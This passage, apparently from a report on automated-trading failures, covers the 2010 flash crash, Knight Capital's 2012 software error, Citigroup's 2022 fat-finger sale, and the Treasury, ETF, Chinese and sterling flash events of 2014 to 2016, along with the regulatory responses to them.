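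During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. Selling pressure eased, more buy orders arrived, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. The E-mini then rose, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

The timing suggests that the pause broke the feedback loop. Five seconds gives a person little time to decide, but it is long for programs that trade in milliseconds, and it let buy orders build up before anyone could trade against them. As with Tuesday's halt in 1987, though, this is only one observation, and buyers might have come in anyway at a price 5% lower than a few minutes earlier.

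The market-wide circuit breakers adopted after 1987 did not halt trading, because the Dow fell by less than 10%, the lowest threshold under the rules then in force. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt.

### Shares at one cent

The pause in Chicago did not apply to shares, and many of them kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Market makers in shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far too quickly, because such a move might come from faulty data or from news the program could not take into account. Before deciding whether to restart, staff checked their data and losses and considered whether the exchanges would later cancel the day's trades. Some firms resumed quoting with wider spreads or in smaller amounts, and others left the market.

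Other safeguards also removed buyers. Some brokerage firms normally fill small customers' orders from their own holdings, but that afternoon they sent most of these orders to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in stocks that had moved sharply, but rival exchanges did not, so orders that could not trade in New York went to exchanges whose order books were emptying.

Some of these orders traded against stub quotes, which are placeholder prices at which market makers never expect to trade. Market makers who had to quote prices at all times could meet that requirement by offering to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. Once the real offers had gone, these were the best prices available. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at around $40, sold for one cent, and a few buyers of other shares paid close to $100,000 a share.

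Stop-loss orders made this worse for small investors. An investor who owns a $40 share might tell a broker to sell if it falls to $36. That order sets the price that triggers the sale but no minimum sale price. If the offers to buy between $36 and one cent have disappeared, the share sells for a cent.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes, however, changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price. The extreme prices occurred where order books had emptied.

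Market makers withdrew partly because many of them had set similar limits on price moves and were responding to the same fall. Their withdrawals also led other firms to withdraw. When one firm left, fewer offers to buy remained, so the next sale pushed the price down further, past the limits of other firms.

### Accounts that blame one culprit

The regulators looked for a mistyped order and found none, though television reports on the day had suggested that someone typed "billion" instead of "million". Compliance Week reported in May 2010 that the regulators' preliminary findings also included no evidence of hacking or terrorism.

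The regulators' account of the crash in their final report includes the fund company's program, an already thin market, resales between high-frequency firms, arbitrage with the share markets and the withdrawal of market makers. Some of the trade press nevertheless blamed the program. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called it "the face of evil behind the crash", although its writer was disappointed that regulators could trace the crash to a single trade, which they had not done. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010), the day after the report's release, that there was "no one culprit".

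The size of the order also suggests that it doesn't fully explain the crash. The order accounts for only about an eighth of the fall under the method that Kyle and Obizhaeva applied to the 1987 crash, and the fund company's earlier sale was at least as large but did not cause a crash.

### High-frequency firms

Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether high-frequency firms had traded differently during the crash. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which of the more than 15,000 accounts were on each side. They picked out accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but always held small positions relative to the amount they traded. They labelled the 16 busiest of these accounts high-frequency traders and the other 190 or so market makers. They classified the accounts using only the first three days, so that unusual trading on 6 May could not remove an account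 from its group.

On all four days, the high-frequency traders' combined position stayed below about 4,000 contracts and the market makers' below 1,500, so neither group held enough to absorb the selling. While prices fell on 6 May, investors building short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building long positions bought. Other traders, probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time, bought most of the difference.

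In their main test, Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second. This relationship changed for market makers during the fall, but for high-frequency traders it was much the same as on the three previous days. The researchers conclude that high-frequency traders did not significantly alter how they managed their positions when the selling overwhelmed the market.

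Despite this result, the high-frequency firms may still have contributed to the crash. On an average day, about 500 contracts were waiting at the best price, with more behind them. At 2:45:28, buy orders at all prices totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, a little over half of the 2,000 these firms had sold a few minutes earlier. As in the loop-gain example with withdrawn offers, an unchanged trading rule can do far more damage once the order book has thinned.

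The same records show that these firms often traded just ahead of price changes. From 3 to 5 May they accounted for 34% of purchases that took standing offers to sell. They made 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts before the price rose, but only 15% among the first 100 at the new price. They were taking the last offers at the old price before slower traders could withdraw or replace them. The pattern was similar on 6 May. In a 2014 version of the paper, the researchers wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of others. The abstract of the published version reports that their trading pattern did not change. The two statements are compatible, but either can be quoted alone to support one side of the debate about these traders' role.

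The trading records leave out orders that traders cancelled before execution, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure how quickly firms withdrew their offers. They also caution that prices and holdings affect each other, so their test cannot identify a cause. The paper does not independently confirm the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators' staff had drawn on an early version of their analysis.

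### The breakdown of arbitrage

Menkveld and Yueshen studied the links between markets instead. Arbitrage normally allows a seller in one market to reach buyers in another. Suppose the futures market can absorb 2,000 contracts for each 1% fall in price, and arbitrageurs can pass another 8,000 on to the share markets for the same fall. A sale of 10,000 contracts then lowers the price by 1%. If the arbitrageurs stop, the futures market has to absorb the whole sale, and the price falls by 5%.

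*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) argues that the usual relationship between the prices of the E-mini and SPY appears to have broken down during the crash. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Menkveld and Yueshen add that share prices had stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the first stocks to show this were the first to crash.

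This seems to contradict the regulators' account, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall to shares by trading as usual. Both can be true if the arbitrageurs passed on the selling for several minutes and then pulled back as prices became unreliable. The order of events does not establish the cause, because arbitrageurs may have left in response to the first signs of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as "suggestive".

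Menkveld and Yueshen also had records of the fund company's trades. They found that about half of its program's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. This contradicts the market data company Nanex, which had argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and so could not have directly used up the buying side of the order book. However, the finding also means that the program waited for buyers more often than descriptions of an indiscriminate seller suggest.

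### Order imbalance before the crash

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011) that the trouble had been building for hours. They used a measure called VPIN, which estimates how one-sided trading is. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume, each about a fiftieth of an average day's volume, and estimates how much of each block buyers initiated and how much sellers initiated. If sellers initiated 30,000 contracts in a block of 48,000 and buyers initiated 18,000, the imbalance is 12,000 out of 48,000, or 0.25. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 50 blocks.

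Market makers who keep buying from well-informed sellers lose money and eventually withdraw. Easley and his co-authors found abnormally high VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading) in the hours before the crash, and suggested that regulators and traders could use it as a warning.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disagreed in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). In their calculations, VPIN reached its record high after the crash, not before it. They also found that it predicted short-term volatility poorly and that most of its apparent success came from a mechanical link with trading volume. Easley and his co-authors defended their method and results in a rejoinder. The dispute is partly about how to classify trades as buying or selling when the data do not show which side initiated them, a choice that can change when VPIN peaks.

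If VPIN worked, it might give people hours of warning before a crash like this one, which left them no time to act once it began. The evidence from 2010 does not establish that it works, because the results depend too much on how VPIN is calculated. An early peak in VPIN also would not identify the cause of the crash, because a market can be fragile for hours without crashing.

### Navinder Sarao's false orders

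In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors charged him with one count of wire fraud, ten of commodities fraud, ten of commodities manipulation and one of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

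Sarao used a program that placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders too, so they stayed visible but rarely traded. According to the US authorities, on 6 May he kept such orders in the market for more than two hours. They were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all E-minis offered for sale. The program changed them more than 19,000 times before he cancelled them at about 2:40 p.m. His profit that day was almost $880,000.

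Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement and the four months he had already spent in a British prison. Prosecutors had not asked for more prison time, partly because he had helped them with other cases. The plea established that he had committed fraud over several years, but the court did not need to decide whether he had caused the crash.

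Sarao's orders could have contributed to the crash. Many trading programs use the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell to predict where the price will go next. A large block of false offers to sell might have led some of them to sell and others to withdraw their offers to buy. In 2015, the CFTC's head of enforcement said Sarao was significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions behind the crash. This was a much more limited claim than the one in headlines that called him the man who crashed the market.

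There are strong reasons to doubt that his role was decisive. At $55,000 a contract, his orders came to between 3,100 and 3,600 contracts. They were not meant to trade, so they did not use up any offers to buy. He used similar methods on many other days without a crash. He also cancelled the orders about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, which should have made the market look less one-sided, but traders discouraged by the orders earlier in the afternoon may not have come back once they were cancelled.

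Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the allegation in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016). They examined the whole order book to the millisecond, including orders that never traded, which Kirilenko and colleagues could not do. In the abstract, reproduced by beSpacific, they call it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. They find the data consistent with the regulators' explanation of a large, badly executed sale in a stressed market, but attach strong disclaimers to any claim about cause. No outsider has the specifications of the programs that were trading that afternoon, as WatersTechnology's summary of the paper, *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, notes, so nobody can simulate the day without Sarao's orders or the fund company's sale.

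Trading records establish that automated systems interacted in the flash crash, with separate programs responding to prices, volumes and offers that the others were changing. The temporary fall was much larger than the sale would normally have caused. How much each participant contributed is disputed, and Sarao's contribution is the least certain.

### Cancelled trades and the first new rules

On the evening of the crash, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. A buyer who had paid $15 for a $40 share lost the purchase, while one who had paid $20 kept it. Because the threshold was chosen after the event, traders could not have known during the fall which purchases would stand. Someone who bought a collapsing share and sold another to balance the risk might have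 had only one of the two trades cancelled. This gave firms a reason to stay out of the market when buyers were most needed. In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that set clearer thresholds in advance.

The SEC had already approved a circuit breaker for individual shares in June. If the price of an S&P 500 share moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped on all US exchanges for five minutes. The rule gave individual shares the kind of pause that had helped in Chicago, and it prevented orders from moving to another exchange when one halted trading. In September the exchanges extended the rule to the rest of the roughly 1,000 largest companies and to several hundred exchange-traded funds. Price bands for individual shares later replaced these pauses.

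In November the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes. Market makers in the shares covered by the new circuit breaker had to keep their quotes within 8% of the best price for most of the day, so they could no longer meet their obligations with an offer to buy at one cent. The rule required them to quote only a small number of shares, and it could not ensure enough buyers in another crash.

The regulators also needed better records. Their staff had spent almost five months working out what happened in a few minutes, partly because each exchange kept its own data and no single record showed an order's path from one market to another. In May 2010 the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, which would record every order in US shares and options along with the customer behind it. The Brady Commission had asked for customer records after the 1987 crash. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, but brokers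 did not start reporting until 2020.

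## Errors at a single firm: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The broker must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker must also review these checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

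Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, was the first firm to pay a penalty under the SEC's market access rule. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

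### The old code on Knight's servers

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped sending smaller orders once the count reached the number the customer wanted.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg afterward. The move broke Power Peg, so if anything activated it, it would keep sending pieces after the tenth trade.

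In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. To mark eligible orders, Knight reused a flag, a setting attached to an order, that had formerly activated Power Peg. Knight planned to delete Power Peg so that the flag would activate only the new code. Technicians began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but one of them missed the last of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

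From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 automated emails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody had acted on them when the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. The defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.

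Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so the flag now activated it there as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held a net position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. Knight lost the $460 million getting out of these positions.

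### Why no limit stopped the router

Knight had a limit that could have caught the error. The unwanted trades went into an internal account with a $2 million position limit. If the positions grew at an even pace, the account passed that limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

Senior staff saw a large position building in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. A separate price check did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

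A firm whose trading system malfunctions needs a kill switch, a control that cancels all the firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Someone has to decide to use it, unless a limit triggers it automatically. Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned, and no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. It also criticised Knight for learning too little from earlier mistakes. In October 2011, after a weekend exercise, one of Knight's desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, which was small compared with the trading loss.

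### Knight and the flash crash

Commentators often list Knight beside the flash crash of 2010. Both were sudden and involved automated trading in US shares. Knight's orders also contributed to price moves of over 5% in 75 stocks, where they made up more than 20% of trading. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other firms' programs presumably reacted to these prices, and some may have pushed them further in the same direction.

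Those reactions do not explain the 4 million trades, however. The router kept sending orders because it had lost its counter, not because other traders had changed a price. The loop ran inside Knight's own software, so the failure does not meet the second condition of the three-part test, and interaction did not cause Knight's loss. Interaction might still have enlarged the price moves in some stocks, but Knight's share of the trading was so large that its own orders could account for much of them.

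In 2010, by contrast, separate firms' programs were responding to one another, and no one could have found that problem by checking the software on one firm's servers.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The Citigroup case is harder to classify because the firm's mistake came just before share prices fell across Europe. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an instruction to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

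The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader missed the error. To check the size of the sale, the trader looked at a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's price. The price data were unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these stopped any single order worth more than $2 billion or covering more than 200 million shares. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click. One soft block was meant to flag any basket worth more than $100 million, but without price data it showed only that the total was unavailable. A final pop-up showed a total of about $196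 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The basket then went to Citigroup's execution program, which splits large orders into small ones and sends them to exchanges. The FCA's figures show how much got through:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket that the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Orders that hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Orders that the execution program rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
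| Orders that the execution program accepted | 284 | $189 billion |
| Orders that it suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's controls therefore stopped most of the basket, and the firm sold only about 0.3% of it, in less than 14 minutes. That was still $1.4 billion, 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

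The trader found the mistake at 9:07 a.m., after noticing that the desk's risk figures were wrong, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 after several attempts. The team that usually monitored such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about the size of the orders but did not escalate them. It was busy calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team emailed that desk at 9:31, after the sale had ended.

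Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

### The missing limit in London

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole sale. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. Citigroup introduced the block there eleven days after the error, with a limit of $4 billion.

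The execution program also had a control that suspended an order if the share's price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the error. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. A lower threshold would have stopped more of the sale, but on volatile days it would also interrupt orders that traders want to send.

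Citigroup, like Knight, had earlier warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised its trading controls since 2018. In May 2018 the firm had bought 2 million shares in a closing auction with no price limit and without the matching sale it had planned. The regulator also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow a trade through all of them.

Under UK rules, firms that use trading algorithms must set limits on orders before they reach the market and must have a kill switch. These controls are good at catching orders that a firm did not mean to send. They offer less protection against interactions between firms, because each firm checks only its own orders. The fund company in 2010 meant to sell its 75,000 futures contracts, so a check for typing errors would not have stopped it.

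### Other firms' programs on 2 May

The wider European index that the trader had selected, which excludes the UK, fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Stockholm's OMX 30 index was among the worst affected and was down 8% at one point, according to *Citi behind trade that caused brief European share plunge* (Cruise, 2022). *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* (Mellor, 2022) put the falls at more than 5% in Belgium and around 3% in the Netherlands. The STOXX 600, which covers all of Europe, lost over 2 percentage points in about two minutes, according to the Lincoln Daily News. The London holiday had reduced trading, so there were probably fewer buyers than usual.

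Both UK regulators wrote that Citigroup's sales "coincided" with the falls, which leaves open how much of the falls Citigroup caused. Their notices are about Citigroup's controls, so the evidence on other firms' programs comes from other sources and is indirect.

Other trading programs were certainly active. According to BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, algorithms accounted for about two-thirds of trading, and turnover on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges rose to about five times its average during the eight minutes around the crash. But every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so these figures do not show whether the other programs were selling alongside Citigroup or buying from it.

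Thinner order books in Stockholm could explain the difference between Stockholm and Amsterdam, even if no local programs joined the selling. Citigroup's own hard blocks could also explain it. They removed the largest orders, worth more than $4 billion each on average, so the remaining sales did not follow the weights of the index. One of Cruise's sources offered a simpler explanation in an early report, that the error involved an index of Swedish companies, but the regulators later found that the basket covered 13 countries.

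Research on crashes other than the one on 2 May 2022 does not settle the question either. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) found that high-frequency traders used up liquidity and made price falls worse in the crashes it studied. *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) found that such traders tended to behave well during very brief crashes on Nasdaq.

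The speed of Citigroup's selling is the best reason to doubt that other programs were needed to cause the steep fall. The FCA found that a limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume would have cancelled every order in the basket, so each order was for roughly a full day's normal trading or more. The execution program spread its sales over the rest of the day according to past trading patterns. Until a control suspended an order, the program was trying to sell that stock about as fast as the whole market normally traded it. By comparison, the fund company's program in 2010 aimed for 9% of volume. Selling at Citigroup's pace could cause a steep fall by itself on a quiet morning. Because the pace depended on past volumes, resales by other firms would not have increased it as they did in 2010.

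Some automated systems probably made the fall smaller. Nasdaq Stockholm halts trading in a share if its price moves too far, and France's market regulator, the AMF (2022), judged that circuit breakers had worked satisfactorily in the crash. But Verena Ross, who chairs ESMA, told Euronews (2022) that a discussion of their design might be warranted.

The role of interaction between automated systems in the Citigroup case is disputed. Many separate systems must have responded to prices that Citigroup had moved, but the evidence does not establish that their responses made the fall larger than Citigroup's sales alone would have.

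## Bonds, exchange-traded funds and volatility products, 2014 to 2018

The crashes of 1987 and 2010 spread from stock index futures to shares. On 15 October 2014, US government bonds, or Treasuries, had a similarly sudden price swing, except that prices rose sharply before falling back. Staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC reconstructed the morning's events in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), usually called the joint staff report.

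A Treasury pays its owner fixed amounts, so a buyer who pays more for it earns a lower annual return, or yield. At 8:30 a.m. the government announced that retail sales had been slightly weaker than economists expected. Based on earlier surprises of this size, the yield on the 10-year Treasury should have fallen by about 0.02 percentage points. It fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. Then, between 9:33 and 9:39, the yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% without any news, equivalent to a rise of roughly 1.4% in the bond's price. Five minutes later it was back at 1.99%. Yields had moved over a wider range within a day only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

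### Automated firms in the Treasury market

More than half of the trading that day came from principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely through automated programs. Most of the rest came from banks' dealers, who also use programs but trade by hand more often. The staff calculated each group's share of trading in 10-year Treasuries and the matching futures:

| | Prices rising, 9:33 to 9:39 | Prices falling, 9:39 to 9:45 |
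|---|---|---|
| Principal trading firms, bonds | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Principal trading firms, futures | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Banks' dealers, bonds | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Banks' dealers, futures | 14.1% | 24.5% |

Over the whole day, however, the principal trading firms' share was about the same as on the 16 other days the staff examined, so their presence alone cannot explain the jump.

Principal trading firms and dealers had both reduced their offers before the episode began. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the order book for 10-year Treasuries held only about 20% of its usual amount. The principal trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but quoted much smaller quantities. The dealers moved their prices further apart and at times offered no bonds for sale.

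The principal trading firms also both bought and sold during the price rise. Some of their programs kept selling to whoever wanted to buy, which is probably why the price moved in small steps without gaps. Others bought aggressively as the price rose. The staff checked whether these purchases came from market makers replacing bonds they had just sold, and found that most of the purchases added to positions the buyers already held.

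The staff found no single cause. Two large purchases of futures, for $300 million and $210 million, came within a minute of the start. Orders of that size were common on other days and did not move prices much, but these two used up offers that sellers were slow to replace. Futures traders can see only the ten best prices on each side of the order book. At 9:39 the rising price brought several large offers to sell 30-year futures into view, and prices then reversed, although most of those offers never traded.

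Some programs may have reacted to delays at the exchange as well as to prices. Just before the jump, a few firms that traded very little that day cancelled a huge number of orders far from the current price. At the peak, about 40 messages reached the exchange every millisecond, and the exchange took longer to process everyone's orders. Some trading programs monitor this delay and change their behaviour when it grows. The staff could not tell whether the delay affected prices.

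They also could not tell whether self-trading affected prices. Principal trading firms run several programs at once, and a firm trades with itself when one of its programs buys from another. A few of these firms did most of the self-trading. Self-trading made up 14.9% of trading in the 10-year bond while prices rose, compared with 5.6% on the other days.

In their presentation of the findings, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues add that worries about global growth and Ebola had left investors ready to overreact to the retail figures. That may explain the first fall in yields, but not the one that began an hour later and reversed within minutes. Trading programs clearly responded to prices that other programs were moving. But the role of this interaction is disputed because, without an identified trigger, nobody can compare the trigger's normal effect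 with what happened.

### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

The electronic platforms for trading Treasuries had no circuit breakers. US shares had them, and by 2015 price bands had replaced the pauses that the SEC approved after the flash crash. Suppose that shares in a fund have traded at an average of $50 over the last five minutes. In the first quarter of an hour of the day, when the bands were twice their normal width, the system worked like this for most large securities:

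1. A computer sets a band 10% either side of the average, from $45 to $55, and updates it as the average moves.
2. Exchanges refuse to trade outside the band. A seller who would accept $43 can offer the shares at $45 and no lower.
3. If the lowest offer reaches $45 and buyers do not clear the offers there within 15 seconds, trading stops on all exchanges for five minutes.
4. The exchange that lists the fund reopens it with an auction, and a new band forms around the new price.

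If many sell orders remain unfilled after the auction, the price can fall straight to the bottom of the new band and trading can halt again. The bands also limit price rises, so they can delay the recovery of a price that has fallen too far.

In *US Equity Market Structure* (2015), Novick, De Jesus and colleagues at BlackRock, one of the largest managers of exchange-traded funds, called Monday 24 August 2015 the first true opportunity to assess the reforms made after the flash crash. Share prices had been falling around the world. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), SPY was more than 5% below Friday's close before the market opened at 9:30. E-mini futures had fallen by 5%, the most their exchange allowed at that hour, so their price could no longer show how much further sellers thought prices should fall.

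The New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards against a disorderly opening delayed many stocks. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading there on time. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses during the day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Price bands on individual securities triggered the pauses, but Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* wrongly attributes them to the market-wide circuit breaker.

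### Why arbitrage in funds stopped

An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and investors trade shares in the fund itself. Arbitrageurs normally keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket. If the fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell the shares in the basket at the same time. Certain large firms can then return fund shares to the fund in exchange for the basket.

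Suppose each share of a fund represents holdings in ten companies, each worth $10 on Friday, so the fund share is worth $100. On Monday morning, five of the holdings open at $9. The other five have not opened and could open anywhere between $7 and $9.50, so the fund share is worth between $80 and $92.50. If worried investors push its price down to $85, an arbitrageur who buys could gain up to $7.50 or lose up to $5. Arbitrageurs usually remove this risk by immediately selling the shares of all ten companies, but five of them are not trading. The fund may also stop trading before the arbitrageur can resell it. It therefore makes sense to wait until the price falls below $80, and each arbitrageur who waits leaves fewer buyers for the fund.

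Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, told its investor committee that some exchange-traded products appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, as would be expected if delayed stock openings were the cause. But that explanation does not fit one of the largest funds, which tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. InvestmentNews points out that this fund was extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks opened on schedule. And 80% of exchange-traded products had no trading pauses, although many of them must have held some of the delayed stocks.

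Exchanges also handled trading that morning in different ways, and the SEC's staff examined the differences, according to the law firm Katten. The SEC later approved a rule requiring other exchanges to wait for a security's listing exchange to reopen it before they resume trading. How much the safeguards added to the falls remains disputed, because a rush of sell orders at the opening would have pushed some funds below the value of their holdings anyway.

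### China's four-day circuit breaker

On 4 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and its loss reached 7% within a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

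Critics argued that the circuit breaker had caused the panic it was supposed to prevent. When the index is down 6% and trading ends for the day at 7%, investors who wait to sell may be stuck with their shares until the next day. Selling immediately avoids that risk, but it brings the limit closer and gives other investors a stronger reason to sell, which economists call the magnet effect. China's two limits were so close together that investors still holding shares after the first pause immediately had to worry about the second limit.

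The speed of the fall on 7 January fits this theory. But there was also bad news, as China's currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese shares also fell by about 6% on 26 January, when no breaker was in force, so the breaker may have affected the timing of the falls more than their size. Individual investors did most of the trading in Chinese shares, so any feedback loop was mainly between an automatic rule and people.

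### The pound's fall on 7 October 2016

A pause can also cause trouble in a market that it does not cover. The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, when few people were trading it, and soon recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, published an inquiry based largely on Bank of England analysis, the BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017). Its timings for the first few minutes are precise:

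| Time | Event | Dollars per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Heavy selling begins | 1.26 |
| 00:07:11 | Market still orderly | 1.25 |
| 00:07:15 | Futures exchange pauses trading for 10 seconds | 1.24 |
| 00:07:29 | Futures reach their lower limit for the day | – |
| 00:07:34 | Offers to buy run out on several platforms | 1.20 |
| 00:07:41 | Lowest trade on the main platform studied | 1.15 |
| 00:09:29 | Futures exchange stops trading for two minutes | – |

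The exchange was the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, whose five-second pause had preceded the recovery in 2010. This time, about four-fifths of the fall came after the pause. Most trading in the pound happens outside that exchange, so sellers could keep selling elsewhere. But some automated market makers were thought to use the futures price as a guide to their own prices. Without it, they would have had a reason to quote more cautiously or stop quoting, and their withdrawal could have led others to withdraw.

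The BIS inquiry concluded that the futures halts may have made the disruption worse, but it could not separate the effect of the first pause from that of the large price moves just before it. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Bank Underground, 2018), by Bank of England staff, also found it difficult to judge how much the pause contributed.

Sales linked to currency options and stop-loss orders could also explain the timing. Banks that have sold currency options often have to sell more pounds as the pound falls, to limit their own losses, and some do this automatically. The largest group of these sales was due at around $1.24, the price at which the futures paused. Together with the stop-loss orders that banks held for clients, the options could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion as the pound fell, while the two platforms that the inquiry studied handled just over £2 billion in ten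 minutes. Some brokers also sold on behalf of small investors, without asking them, once the investors' losses grew too large. This was an early example of the forced liquidation that hit cryptocurrency markets in 2025.

The FCA later examined about 30,000 trades in currency derivatives, contracts whose value depends on an exchange rate. According to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), banks and other dealers cut their trading in these contracts from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million. The share of trading by hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders rose from 35% to 98%, but they traded too little to stop sterling's fall.

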